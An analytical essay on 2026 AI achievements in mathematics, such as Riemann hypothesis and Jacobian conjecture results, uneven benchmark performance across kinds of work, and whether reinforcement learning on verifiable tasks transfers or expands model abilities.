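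The counterexample is a map in three variables whose Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere. It sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, so the input can't always be recovered from the output. Checking this takes only a short calculation. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed the counterexample with another proof checker, Isabelle, the day it was announced. They report that Alpöge credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work leading to the map.

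The answer wasn't common knowledge. In *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026), a blogger describes asking Claude, a day or two after the counterexample appeared, what mathematicians had believed before it. Claude replied that no counterexample existed.

The mathematician Terence Tao explained the map in simpler terms a day after the announcement, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (Tao, 2026). He starts from the multiplication of a linear polynomial by a quadratic one, which gives a cubic. The cubic with roots 1, 2 and 3 could have come from a linear factor of (*z* − 1), (*z* − 2) or (*z* − 3), multiplied by a quadratic with the other two roots, so we can't undo the multiplication in general. But if we know that the linear factor's root is close to 1, we can still tell which root belongs to it after a slight change to the cubic, because the roots move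 only slightly. Once we also fix how the two factors share any constant multiplier, we can undo the multiplication locally.

The remaining step is to restrict the pairs of factors to a set equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao proves by calculation that one kind of restriction works, but he says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for why.

So the ingredients were elementary, but the combination was new. People worked out this explanation afterwards, so Claude may not have found the map this way. The conjecture remains open in two dimensions, the case experts mostly care about, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*.

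### The quasi-Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about how evenly prime numbers are spread. A standard formula estimates how many primes there are up to any number *x*. For *x* = 10¹², the estimate is too high by only 38,263 out of 37.6 billion primes. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann conjectured that a certain function, the zeta function, equals zero only at some well-understood points and at points on a particular line. If he was right, the error never grows much faster than the square root of *x*, and for *x* = 10¹² it must be below about 1.1 million. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis allows the error to grow faster, like *x* to some fixed power between one half and one. This weaker claim was also unproved until October 2026.

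On 6 October, OpenAI released several hundred results, including its model's proof of the weaker hypothesis. Within two weeks, number theorists understood the proof well enough to assess it. It uncovers hidden connections between old concepts, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), although mathematicians had long expected that a proof would need new ones. It relies partly on techniques that Maksym Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn pioneered, and Dunn calls it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford University considered it by far the most important AI achievement in mathematics up to then.

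Both sides can cite Dunn's verdict. Sceptics can say the model recombined known ideas, as they had always said models do, but the people who had invented some of those ideas had not seen how they fitted together. In Boden's terms, this is combinational creativity of a very high order. If recombination can produce a result like this, describing a proof as recombination tells us little about which problems a model will fail to solve.

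*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) quotes Tao as saying in March that the Riemann hypothesis would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas that seemed unrelated. New connections were enough for the weaker hypothesis.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November, Alpöge announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, written in 17 million lines of Lean. The communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified the proof the next day. Their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks: experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, dozens of people compiled the code without errors, two tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof.

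Alpöge and Claude both contributed ideas. By his own account, Alpöge was trying to combine two ideas that had worked on a simpler problem, and he chose a setting in which they might also work for primes. Claude had a technical command of that setting that Alpöge lacked. The argument builds a long chain of "theta lifts", which carry functions from one symmetrical setting to another, and Claude suggested that the chain's length should be about the square root of the number up to which one is counting primes. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes him as writing that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

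Experts can say less about what is new in this proof than in the quasi-Riemann case. In late November, Williams judged the proof too long and rough for anyone to tell whether it contained ideas that would help elsewhere. In *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Naskręcki (2026) divides it into one hard estimate, which is an upper bound on a sum over primes, and two well-understood steps that derive the hypothesis from that bound. Any major new idea is therefore probably in the estimate. Its tools include theta lifts and Galois representations, which number theorists already used. Alpöge calls some of the ideas in the simpler problem new, but he is judging his own work with Claude.

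### Could search and checking be enough?

If a program can check proofs automatically, an AI system might need little insight to find one, because it could generate enormous numbers of attempts and discard the failures. Some systems depend heavily on such checking. Quanta Magazine mentions one, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, which relies on the proof checker Lean.

Tao thinks that brute force was highly unlikely to find the Jacobian counterexample, even though it should be the easiest of the four to find this way because checking a candidate takes little time. Three polynomials of degree seven in three variables have 360 coefficients between them, and making their Jacobian determinant constant means satisfying 1,329 equations. (Tao's post gives 1,299, but the formula beside it works out to 1,329.) Even if every coefficient had to be −1, 0 or 1, there would be more than 10¹⁷¹ maps to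 try.

The actual map has only 16 terms when written out in full, and a good deal of symmetry, so a better search could try only short, symmetrical maps and have far fewer candidates. But choosing that restriction takes a mathematical idea, and a checker that only accepts or rejects finished maps can't supply it. Similarly, Lean can confirm that a step in a long proof is valid, but a valid step may not help complete the proof. If Bubeck's account is right, the unit distance disproof didn't use a checker.

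The objection is stronger against claims about reliability. A company can try many problems and publish only its successes, so several hundred results in one release are weak evidence of reliability unless we know how many problems the model attempted. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) lists 50 claims of AI-assisted results on open problems, 14 of them related to Erdős, and warns against treating the list as a count of problems that AI has solved. The Gemini study is more useful because it gives the number of conjectures tried, even if some were already solved. In that study, Aletheia failed on nearly all the conjectures, although newer models would presumably do better.

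### Proofs that nobody understands

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that AI proofs lack what makes a proof valuable. A traditional proof lets readers see that a theorem is true without trusting anybody. To do this, it has to be intelligible, and mathematicians have to be able to share its ideas. A Lean file of 17 million lines may be correct, but it gives the reader no insight. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, quoted by McBurnett, made a similar point about the Riemann proof: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Brian Conrad, another mathematician, called it "frankly completely outrageous" for Alpöge to release a proof he did not fully understand.

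Persiflage (2026) disagrees with Conrad in *Initial Thoughts on RH*, a post on a number theorist's blog. Persiflage argues that a proof could once exist only if its author understood it, but that finding a proof and understanding it are now separate achievements. The post uses a comparison from the mathematician Daniel Litt, in which Alpöge took a book containing a proof off the shelf of the Library of Babel, an imaginary library of every possible book. In a footnote, Persiflage accepts a reader's criticism that this makes Alpöge sound too passive. The comparison is also unfair to Claude, because nearly every book in such a library is gibberish and finding the right one is the hard part.

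For part (a), a correct proof solves the problem even if nobody understands it. Understanding does matter for judging originality, because a proof can contain new ideas that nobody has noticed yet. It is premature to conclude that a proof adds no ideas before anyone understands it. People explained the Jacobian counterexample within about a day and the quasi-Riemann proof within two weeks.

The Riemann proof is taking longer. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge first said the proof would take more than 250,000 pages in ordinary prose, then said that this had been a joke and the true figure was 60,000. Much of that length was evidently unnecessary, because within days Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, cut the Lean code to about 300,000 lines.

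Readable accounts have followed, but they still don't fully explain the hard estimate. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), a 265-page guide written with the help of three AI systems, reduces the estimate to thirteen hypotheses but proves none of them outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a much shorter derivation but does not derive the arithmetic bound it depends on. The parts people can now explain are mostly standard, so any major new idea in the proof is probably in the part they can't yet explain.

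There is some indirect evidence that the method applies beyond the original problem. McBurnett reports that within ten days the company Axiom extended it to a more general form of the hypothesis for families of number systems. The extension depends on three published theorems that Axiom has not formalised.

Tao thinks mathematicians should give less credit for proving a result first and more for what he calls digestion, which includes explaining a proof, checking it and finding a result's "right proof rather than its first proof". His post on the Jacobian counterexample is an example of digestion, and he used a chatbot to confirm some of the calculations in it. But he considers AI's record at exposition "decidedly mixed", because models dwell on trivial points and rush past the interesting ones. If so, models have become better at finding proofs than at explaining them, whereas a person who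 finds a long proof can usually explain it because they had to understand it to find it.

### Who chose the questions?

People had posed all four problems and, in some cases, had also suggested how to attack them. The same is true of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI announced a solution on 8 September. Hours earlier, Tristan Buckmaster had described progress that he and Alpöge had made by building on a programme begun by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa (*Navier-Stokes and Lean*, 2026).

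Choosing a question doesn't solve it, however. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is no less impressive because someone else posed the problem. Help with the approach matters more, because it can remove much of the difficulty. According to the published accounts, the model did the largest share of the work in the unit distance case, where it produced the disproof in one go. The model's share is harder to isolate in the Riemann case, where Alpöge chose the setting and Claude did much of the rest, so that proof is better evidence of what a model can do with an expert than of what it can do alone.

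### Inventing concepts and questions

The harder part of the objection is that mathematicians also decide which questions are worth asking and invent the concepts needed to ask them. This ability overlaps with proving theorems, because someone has to think of each intermediate statement in a long proof. Claude's suggestion about the chain of theta lifts was an idea of this kind. But an intermediate statement succeeds if the theorem follows from it, whereas mathematicians may need years to find out whether a new definition is useful. A model could therefore be excellent at proving stated conjectures but poor at inventing concepts.

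There is much less evidence about the second ability. Aletheia wrote a paper in arithmetic geometry without human intervention, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*. But *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* traces the problem to earlier work by three mathematicians, so Aletheia did not have to invent the subject.

A result from August comes closer. Researchers at Anthropic asked Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. It failed, but it found an unrequested result about the zeta function. Anthropic reports that Claude was sceptical of the finding at first, then volunteered to write it up and recommended that a human number theorist validate it. Claude evidently recognised that the result was worth reporting, which requires some judgement of what mathematicians value. Still, the result was close to the original question, and Anthropic describes it as extending mathematicians'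 existing ideas.

The quasi-Riemann proof is the best-understood of the major results in number theory, and it introduced no new concepts. The problem turned out not to need any, so the proof doesn't show whether the model could have invented them. Alpöge thinks the Riemann proof shows that mathematics still lacks the right concepts, because he takes real difficulty as a sign of a bad setup. Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT expect AI to help by "enlarging the space in which new questions can be asked", as McBurnett quotes them. This is a forecast, and Etingof has consulted part-time for Anthropic since July. Better evidence would be a definition or conjecture that a model proposed unprompted and that mathematicians adopted because it made other problems easier.

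## How far code is ahead of other work, and why

Part (b), the claim that skill at code doesn't extend evenly to other work, needs evidence from fields where a computer can't mark the work the way it can mark a program or a formal proof. These include design work, such as logos and floor plans, and research, where nobody may know for years whether a project was worth starting.

### Scores in different kinds of work

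*Remote Labor Index* (RLI; Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on an unusually wide range of paid work. Its 240 projects, most of them from freelance platforms, fall into 23 categories, including architecture, animation and audio production. A professional had already completed each project, and the agent gets the original brief and files and does the job again. Three people then compare its work with the professional's. The agent succeeds if most of them think its work meets the brief at least as well and that a reasonable client would accept it.

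In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or about six. Across all the agents, 46% of the work was poor and 36% was incomplete. Some videos lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes, and a house might look different from one 3D view to the next. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2*. The practical ceiling is probably below 100%, since even a second freelancer would presumably not match the original professional every time.

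Agents do far better in theoretical physics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research calculations, a typical one of which would take a world expert about a day or less. The answers are numbers that nobody could guess, so the researchers could mark them automatically. GPT-6 Astra, with web access and OpenAI's Codex harness, got 49 right at about $2.33 each. The researchers had at first marked several of those answers wrong because the experts' own solutions contained mistakes.

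Only the final answers counted, and *PHYRD* (2026), another physics benchmark, warns that a matching number doesn't establish that the reasoning behind it is valid. The problems also called for known techniques. One required adapting a published calculation from five dimensions to four. Astra did this correctly, but two weaker agents, running Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged, as we would expect if they were recalling the calculation without adapting it.

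Results in AI research are mixed. OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates how often agents used by the company's own researchers finish a task without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the October estimates as 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

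Researchers also have to decide which experiment to run next. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests this skill on eight AI research problems. The model under test designs the experiments and interprets the results, while a second model, the same for every participant, writes the code. The score is the computing time the best human expert needs to reach a result, divided by the time the model needs to reach the same result. If the expert needs 40 hours on one chip and the model needs 20, the model scores 2.

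Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. With so few problems, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but it lies entirely above the experts' score of 1. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems that were easy to verify and that gave quick feedback, so they warn that the test may overstate progress.

Anthropic's page also compares models across many kinds of work, but groups the tests by type of task rather than occupation. The table shows some of the page's figures and adds the physics results.

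| Kind of work | Test | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | FrontierSWE v2 | 69.9% | 62.3% | 65.5% |
| Software | FrontierCode 2.0 | 49.1% | 45.5% | 42.8% |
| Scientific research | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 74.6% | 58.7% | 68.1% |
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | 66.1% | 61.2% | 52.0% |
| Business workflows | AutomationBench | 51.4% | 42.5% | 41.4% |
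| Freelance projects | RLI | 41.3% | 21.3% | 20.8% |
| Theoretical physics | TheoPhysEval | no result | 92% | 98% |

The scores are uneven, as part (b) predicts, but code isn't the highest. All three models score lowest on freelance projects, and the two with physics results score highest on physics.

Success also varies widely within software. Fable 5.2's two coding scores are 21 points apart, and the lower one is only 8 points above its RLI score. At OpenAI, agents were about three times as successful at monitoring training runs as at writing serving code, which is the more typical programming task. In the 2025 RLI results, agents did well on code for interactive charts, but they also built web games that worked but looked amateurish. The RLI leaves out back-end development, the part of software that users don't see, because evaluators couldn't easily judge it on a web-based platform. It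 may thus omit some of the freelance work that agents do best.

### Are the tests equally hard?

These percentages depend on how hard the test designers made the tasks. For *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) built 20 tasks from real laboratory decisions and reworked any that an agent passed trivially. Chandra and colleagues kept physics problems even if agents could solve them. If the two teams had swapped policies, the same models would probably have scored lower on physics and higher on the laboratory tasks.

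One way to compare difficulty across fields is to measure how long tasks take people. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the evaluation organisation METR timed people with relevant expertise and proposed a measure called the 50% time horizon. A model with a horizon of two hours succeeds half the time on tasks that typically take people two hours. If the same model had a horizon of two hours in software and ten minutes in design, the difference would not depend on how many hard tasks each test contained.

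OpenAI's figures show how much task length can affect success. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in October, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) therefore fell by a little over a third, from 0.85 to 0.54, when the length doubled. If another doubling had the same effect, the agents would complete about 25% of tasks that take around 12 hours. GPT-6 Astra scores 20.8% on the RLI, where the median project took a professional 11.5 hours.

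So the greater length of freelance projects could explain much of the gap between them and OpenAI's research tasks. The calculation is rough because it extends a trend from two points and OpenAI's researchers choose what to delegate. They also changed what they delegated between March and October, so better agents may not explain all of the rise from 23% to 46% in the shorter band.

The difference in task length is too small to explain why Astra did so much better on physics problems than on freelance projects. It solved 98% of the physics problems, which take an expert up to a day, but succeeded on only about a fifth of the freelance projects, half of which took 11.5 hours or less.

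Human time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty because it depends on who does the work. The physics calculation in four dimensions took an author of the original paper about a day, but Chandra and colleagues estimate that other experts would have needed several. A freelancer's hours may include slow manual work, such as redrawing a plan, that software can do in seconds. In November, METR's own researchers warned in a report's title that capabilities relevant to AI research "are getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

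Another correction is to compare models with people on the same tasks. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better and compared their choices with those of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, and the researchers agree with one another an estimated 77% of the time, so the model covered only about a third of the distance between guessing and the human level. Its 60% is therefore not directly comparable with its successor's 41.3% on the RLI. A similar correction for the RLI would require several freelancers to work from each brief, so that evaluators could see how often one professional matches another.

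### Why code might be ahead

Even after these corrections, there are large differences to explain. The usual explanations begin with what makes software different from other work.

Public code is plentiful, so models may be better at coding because they have trained on more of it. Exposure to written material clearly helps. Without web search, Astra solved 46 of the 50 physics problems, and Opus 5.5 solved as many as it did with search. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised much of the research literature. But Astra does much better on these physics problems than on either coding test, even though there must be far less text on theoretical physics than on programming. The amount of data can't explain that difference. It may matter more whether the data include the methods a task requires.

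Software also suits models because most of what a programmer needs is text, including the code, the error messages and usually the instructions, whereas an architect has to look at drawings. Mazeika and colleagues trace many of the 2025 failures to agents that couldn't verify and correct their own work, especially when this meant looking or listening. Yet some of the few successes were in sound, such as separating a singer's voice from the accompaniment, and the research proposals in TASTE show that a task can be entirely text and still be hard for a model. Reading images is also not the only obstacle in freelance work. Astra scores 71.0% on a chart-reading test, close to Fable 5.2's 73.4%, but only half as high as Fable 5.2 on the RLI.

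Another advantage of code is immediate feedback. A programmer can run a program, see what went wrong and try again within seconds. GPT-5.4, for example, succeeded in Brainfuck once it could run and revise its programs freely and had other tools. The two tests of experimental judgement also suggest that feedback helps. In TasteVal, models see the result of each experiment before they design the next, and Opus 5.5 beat the best experts. In LabBench, an agent has to commit to one next step, and Opus 5.5 met only 40.5% of the criteria derived from what the laboratory decided.

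Reilly and colleagues found that a one-sentence hint was often enough to show that an agent had the necessary knowledge. However, biology and AI research differ in more than the speed of feedback, and a step the laboratory didn't choose might have worked just as well. Feedback also isn't always necessary, since according to Bubeck, the unit distance disproof needed no program to test it.

Commercial investment is the hardest cause to assess, because the leading companies don't publish how they divide their spending between fields. They have a reason to favour code, since their own staff work with it all day. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at list prices. But investment works through things like better training data or more practice tasks, so it doesn't compete with the other explanations. It also doesn't predict some of the results. OpenAI serves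 models to more than a billion people, which gives it a strong reason to automate its serving code, yet its agents did worst at that work. Theoretical physics is a much smaller market, but Astra is nearly perfect on the physics test.

The best-supported explanation is automatic checking. Unlike feedback, it matters during training, when reinforcement learning favours attempts that pass. Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that models improve steadily at code and mathematics because these are "verifiable domains". In his view, a model in these domains has to absorb enough examples of what the steps look like to put together a plausible answer, which a program can then verify. It doesn't have to learn a general reasoning process. The physics results fit this explanation, because a calculation with a numerical answer is also easy to mark. The RLI results are harder to fit, because models have improved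 quickly at freelance projects even though no program can mark most of them.

### Novelty and checking

Models may fail at new problems because the results are hard to check, meaning that no program can reliably mark them. The original claim, that models write code well but can't cope with anything truly new, attributes these failures to novelty. Research is both new and hard to check, while everyday programming is neither, so comparing the two can't show which difference matters. The table separates novelty from difficulty of checking.

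| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | An ordinary Python function. The best models almost always get it right. | Routine freelance design. The best overall RLI score is 41.3%. |
| **New** | An open conjecture. Models have settled several famous ones, but their success rate is unknown. | Choosing a research direction. Fable 5 agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with 77% among the experts. |

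The most useful comparison is between new problems that are easy to check and familiar ones that are hard to check, because models should do worse on the new problems if novelty is the main obstacle and worse on the familiar ones if checking is. The physics problems belong between the two rows, since their answers were new but their methods were not. They were still less routine than designing a logo, yet Astra scored 98% on them and only 20.8% on freelance projects, the opposite of what we would expect if novelty were the main obstacle. The ARC-AGI-3 results are further evidence that models can handle novelty when success is easy to recognise.

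Novelty may still have an effect. Within the easy-to-check column, models are much more reliable on ordinary functions than on open conjectures, but conjectures are also harder for people. The scores in the other column measure different things, so we can't subtract one from the other. The RLI also mixes routine design with unusual commissions and some programming, and its published scores don't separate out the familiar projects.

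Automated tests of design judgement are not yet a good substitute for human evaluators. In *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste*, Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) describe their test, in which a model had to say which of two designs experts preferred. In the first round, a program that always chose the first design would have scored 95.6% because of how the pairs were ordered.

The evidence is thinnest on choosing research directions. TasteVal doesn't test this, because its researchers supplied the problem and a measurable goal. In political science, Hall and Myers (2026) found in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. Chandra and colleagues had a similar impression in physics. When asked for new problems, agents dwelt on details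 that a person might find uninteresting. They were also poor at switching to a simpler related problem when the original was too hard. The physicists stress that they can't quantify this and that others may have had different experiences.

Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, tried to measure on a large scale how well models choose research ideas. They gave models the research literature up to 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals, and compared them with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but were far behind on the specific approaches. The comparison measures how well models predict what researchers will do, which isn't the same as choosing well, because a brilliant idea that nobody pursued in 2026 would score badly.

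The human advantage in ideas may be shrinking. OpenAI's staff credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said Codex had helped produce key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher expressed "no confidence" that the human advantage would last.

### Hard cases for the checking explanation

Automatic checking can help a model improve at a task without making the task easy. Engineers can test whether serving code gives the right output and measure how fast it runs, yet agents finished only a quarter of these tasks unaided. The two coding tests can also be checked automatically, and even Fable 5.2 fails between 30% and 51% of the time. A checker can reject bad attempts, but if almost every attempt is bad, few are left to train on or to use on the job.

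Serving code may also be harder to check than it looks, because a program can pass its tests on one machine and then fail when thousands of people use it at once. Even in mathematics, which has definite answers, a correct answer can be slow to confirm. The day after releasing its October mathematical results, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others.

Models also do well at some work that no program can mark, which is the opposite kind of hard case. In 2025, agents failed at nearly everything in the RLI, but a few of their logos, sound effects and written reports were as good as the professionals' or better. Progress on the RLI since then has been faster than in code. Between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, the RLI score rose from 17.9% to 41.3%, while the score on FrontierSWE v2 rose from 56.3% to 69.9%. The odds of success more than tripled on the RLI's freelance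 projects but didn't quite double on the coding test.

People may be checking the work that a program can't check. The RLI's evaluators needed an average of 11.4 minutes to decide whether an agent had succeeded at a job that typically took a professional 11.5 hours. Developers can pay people to make similar judgements and train models on the results, though Anthropic's page doesn't say whether Fable 5.2 improved this way.

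For this to work, the judgements have to be consistent. Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time about whether an agent had succeeded. But the evaluators rejected nearly all the work, and two people who each rejected 97% of it at random would also agree about 94% of the time. Comparisons of two agents' work give better evidence that the judgements are informative, though noisy. Evaluators could prefer either agent's work or call it a tie, and they agreed 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. They chose opposite winners only 5.9% of the time.

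This suggests a broader version of the checking explanation, that models' progress depends on how quickly and easily a person or program can tell good work from bad. Running a test suite takes seconds, judging a logo takes minutes, and checking a proof written in ordinary prose may take days or weeks. Judging a research direction can take years, and even then nobody knows what the alternatives would have produced. If this explanation is right, models should catch up in design well before they catch up in choosing what to research. It would count against the explanation if models became as good as experienced researchers at choosing directions before anyone had found a faster way to judge them.

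## What training on code and mathematics carries over

Developers can give a model almost unlimited practice at code and mathematics, because a program can check the answers. If this practice also made the model better at other work, the progress that part (b) describes might become less uneven. Researchers call it "transfer" when training on one kind of task changes performance on another.

To measure transfer from code to law, researchers could train one copy of a model on code, leave a second copy unchanged, and give both the same law exam. The difference in their scores would be the transfer. A single model being good at both code and law doesn't demonstrate transfer, because its developers may have trained it on both.

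### Code in pre-training

In one of the first controlled comparisons, *To Code, or Not To Code?* (2024), Viraat Aryabumi and colleagues at Cohere pre-trained models of 470 million to 2.8 billion parameters with and without code. Adding code improved scores on reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2% and on factual knowledge by up to 4.2%. These are relative gains, so an 8.2% gain would raise a score of 50 to about 54.

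The same year, Jackson Petty, Sjoerd van Steenkiste and Tal Linzen found that training on more code brought losses as well as gains. In one version of their experiment code replaced text, and in the other it was added to the same amount of text, because replacing text might do harm simply by leaving the model less to learn from. More code helped with mathematics and with turning sentences into formal structures, but it could hurt performance on tasks that depend on grammar, word forms or knowledge of the world. The two studies therefore disagree about factual knowledge, perhaps because they used different training mixtures and tests.

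In 2025, Abdul Waheed and colleagues tested which features of code help by damaging code in various ways before fine-tuning models on it. Disrupting its structure did more harm than disrupting its meaning, and pseudocode or flowcharts could work as well as real programs. This suggests that models benefit from seeing a procedure laid out in explicit steps, whether or not it is in a programming language. It also fits Ruis and colleagues' finding that documents explaining a method had the most influence on models' answers to mathematical questions. But the pre-training comparisons used models that are tiny by current standards, and the leading developers don't appear to have published similar comparisons for their own models.

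### How RLVR changes a model

Most recent transfer experiments concern reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In a common version, called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), training repeats these steps:

1. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, often eight. Its output is partly random, so the attempts differ.
2. A program marks each attempt, usually 1 for right and 0 for wrong.
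3. The training software gives each attempt an "advantage", which is its mark minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. The software adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage become more likely, and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely. The larger the advantage, the stronger the push.

If one attempt in eight succeeds, the average mark is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.125)/0.33, or about +2.65, and each failure gets −0.38.

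| Successes in eight attempts | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A rare success has a large effect, but when every attempt fails, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) calculate in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* that if each attempt has a 10% chance of success, 43% of groups of eight attempts give no signal. At a 5% chance the share is 66%, and at 1% it would be 92%. The model therefore learns least from the problems that are hardest for it.

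One remedy is to show the model worked examples first. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), models had to apply a chain of four operations to a string of letters. Models trained with reinforcement learning alone stayed below 3% accuracy. A warm-up on worked examples brought the models to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised that to about 50% with half the total training budget. Another remedy is partial credit. Mehta and colleagues gave a mark of 0.25 to an attempt that met three of twelve requirements, so the software could rank attempts even if none was completely right.

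GRPO gives every token in a successful attempt the same advantage, including tokens in a mistaken step that happened to do no harm. Comparing successes with failures partly corrects this, because a bad step usually appears more often in failed attempts than in successful ones. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) compared GRPO with a simpler method that discards the failures and trains the model to imitate its successes. The simpler method led to many more invalid steps, because the model also imitated the mistakes in its successful attempts.

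### More able or only more reliable?

RLVR can strengthen only what the model produces at least occasionally. This raises the question of whether it gives a model new abilities or just makes it more reliable at things it could already do. Researchers usually test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

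pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance (1 − 0.99²⁵⁶) of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, which is its pass@256. Pass@256 roughly measures which problems a model can solve at all, while pass@1 measures how reliably it solves them. If RLVR added abilities, the trained model should solve more problems than the base model (the same model before RLVR) even when both have hundreds of attempts.

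In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared open models, mostly from the Qwen2.5 family, before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on mathematics, code and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts.

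Both results can be true at once. Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves the first 50% of the time and the second 1% of the time. Its average pass@1 is 25.5% and its average pass@256 is 96%. Training then raises the success rate on the first problem to 90% and lowers it on the second to zero. Average pass@1 rises to 45%, but average pass@256 falls to 50%.

With so many attempts, a model might guess some answers correctly. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the base model's chains of thought on the 25 hardest school mathematics problems it had solved, and found at least one correct chain for 24 of them. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the similar results in code, where a program has to pass a whole set of tests.

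They also argued that the trained models' solutions were already present in the base models. As evidence, they showed that a base model assigned high probability to the text its trained version wrote. But this test used only two competition problems, so it is much weaker evidence than the pass@k curves.

### Replies from longer and different training

One reply is that Yue and colleagues' models hadn't trained for long enough. Abdulsalam and colleagues cite ProRL, a 2025 study in which prolonged reinforcement learning enabled a model to solve some problems that the base model had failed despite many attempts. ProRL also used a wide variety of tasks, which may matter more than the extra time. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), Chen, Zheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the same mathematics problems for 20 rounds. On two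 harder benchmarks, the last 15 rounds raised average pass@1 only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Chen and colleagues attribute the lack of gain in average pass@256 to practice on problems the model could already solve. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its success rate is probably around one in eight, so its pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds, is already practically 100%. More practice on that problem can't raise the figure, but it can make the model abandon approaches that it needs for other problems. The researchers found that some problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during training. The average didn't show this gain because the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems.

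The model did better when Chen and colleagues trained it only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, and its pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. For this training, they used a version of the method that penalises wrong attempts even when there is no correct one to compare them with. Their final method, which concentrates on such problems but also uses others, raised pass@256 from 53.3% to 63.3% on the 2025 AIME, a gain of three problems out of 30. On the three larger benchmarks, it matched the base model or beat it by less than half a point. These results are good evidence that RLVR needn't reduce the range of problems a model can solve, but weaker evidence that it expands that range.

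### Building skills from other skills

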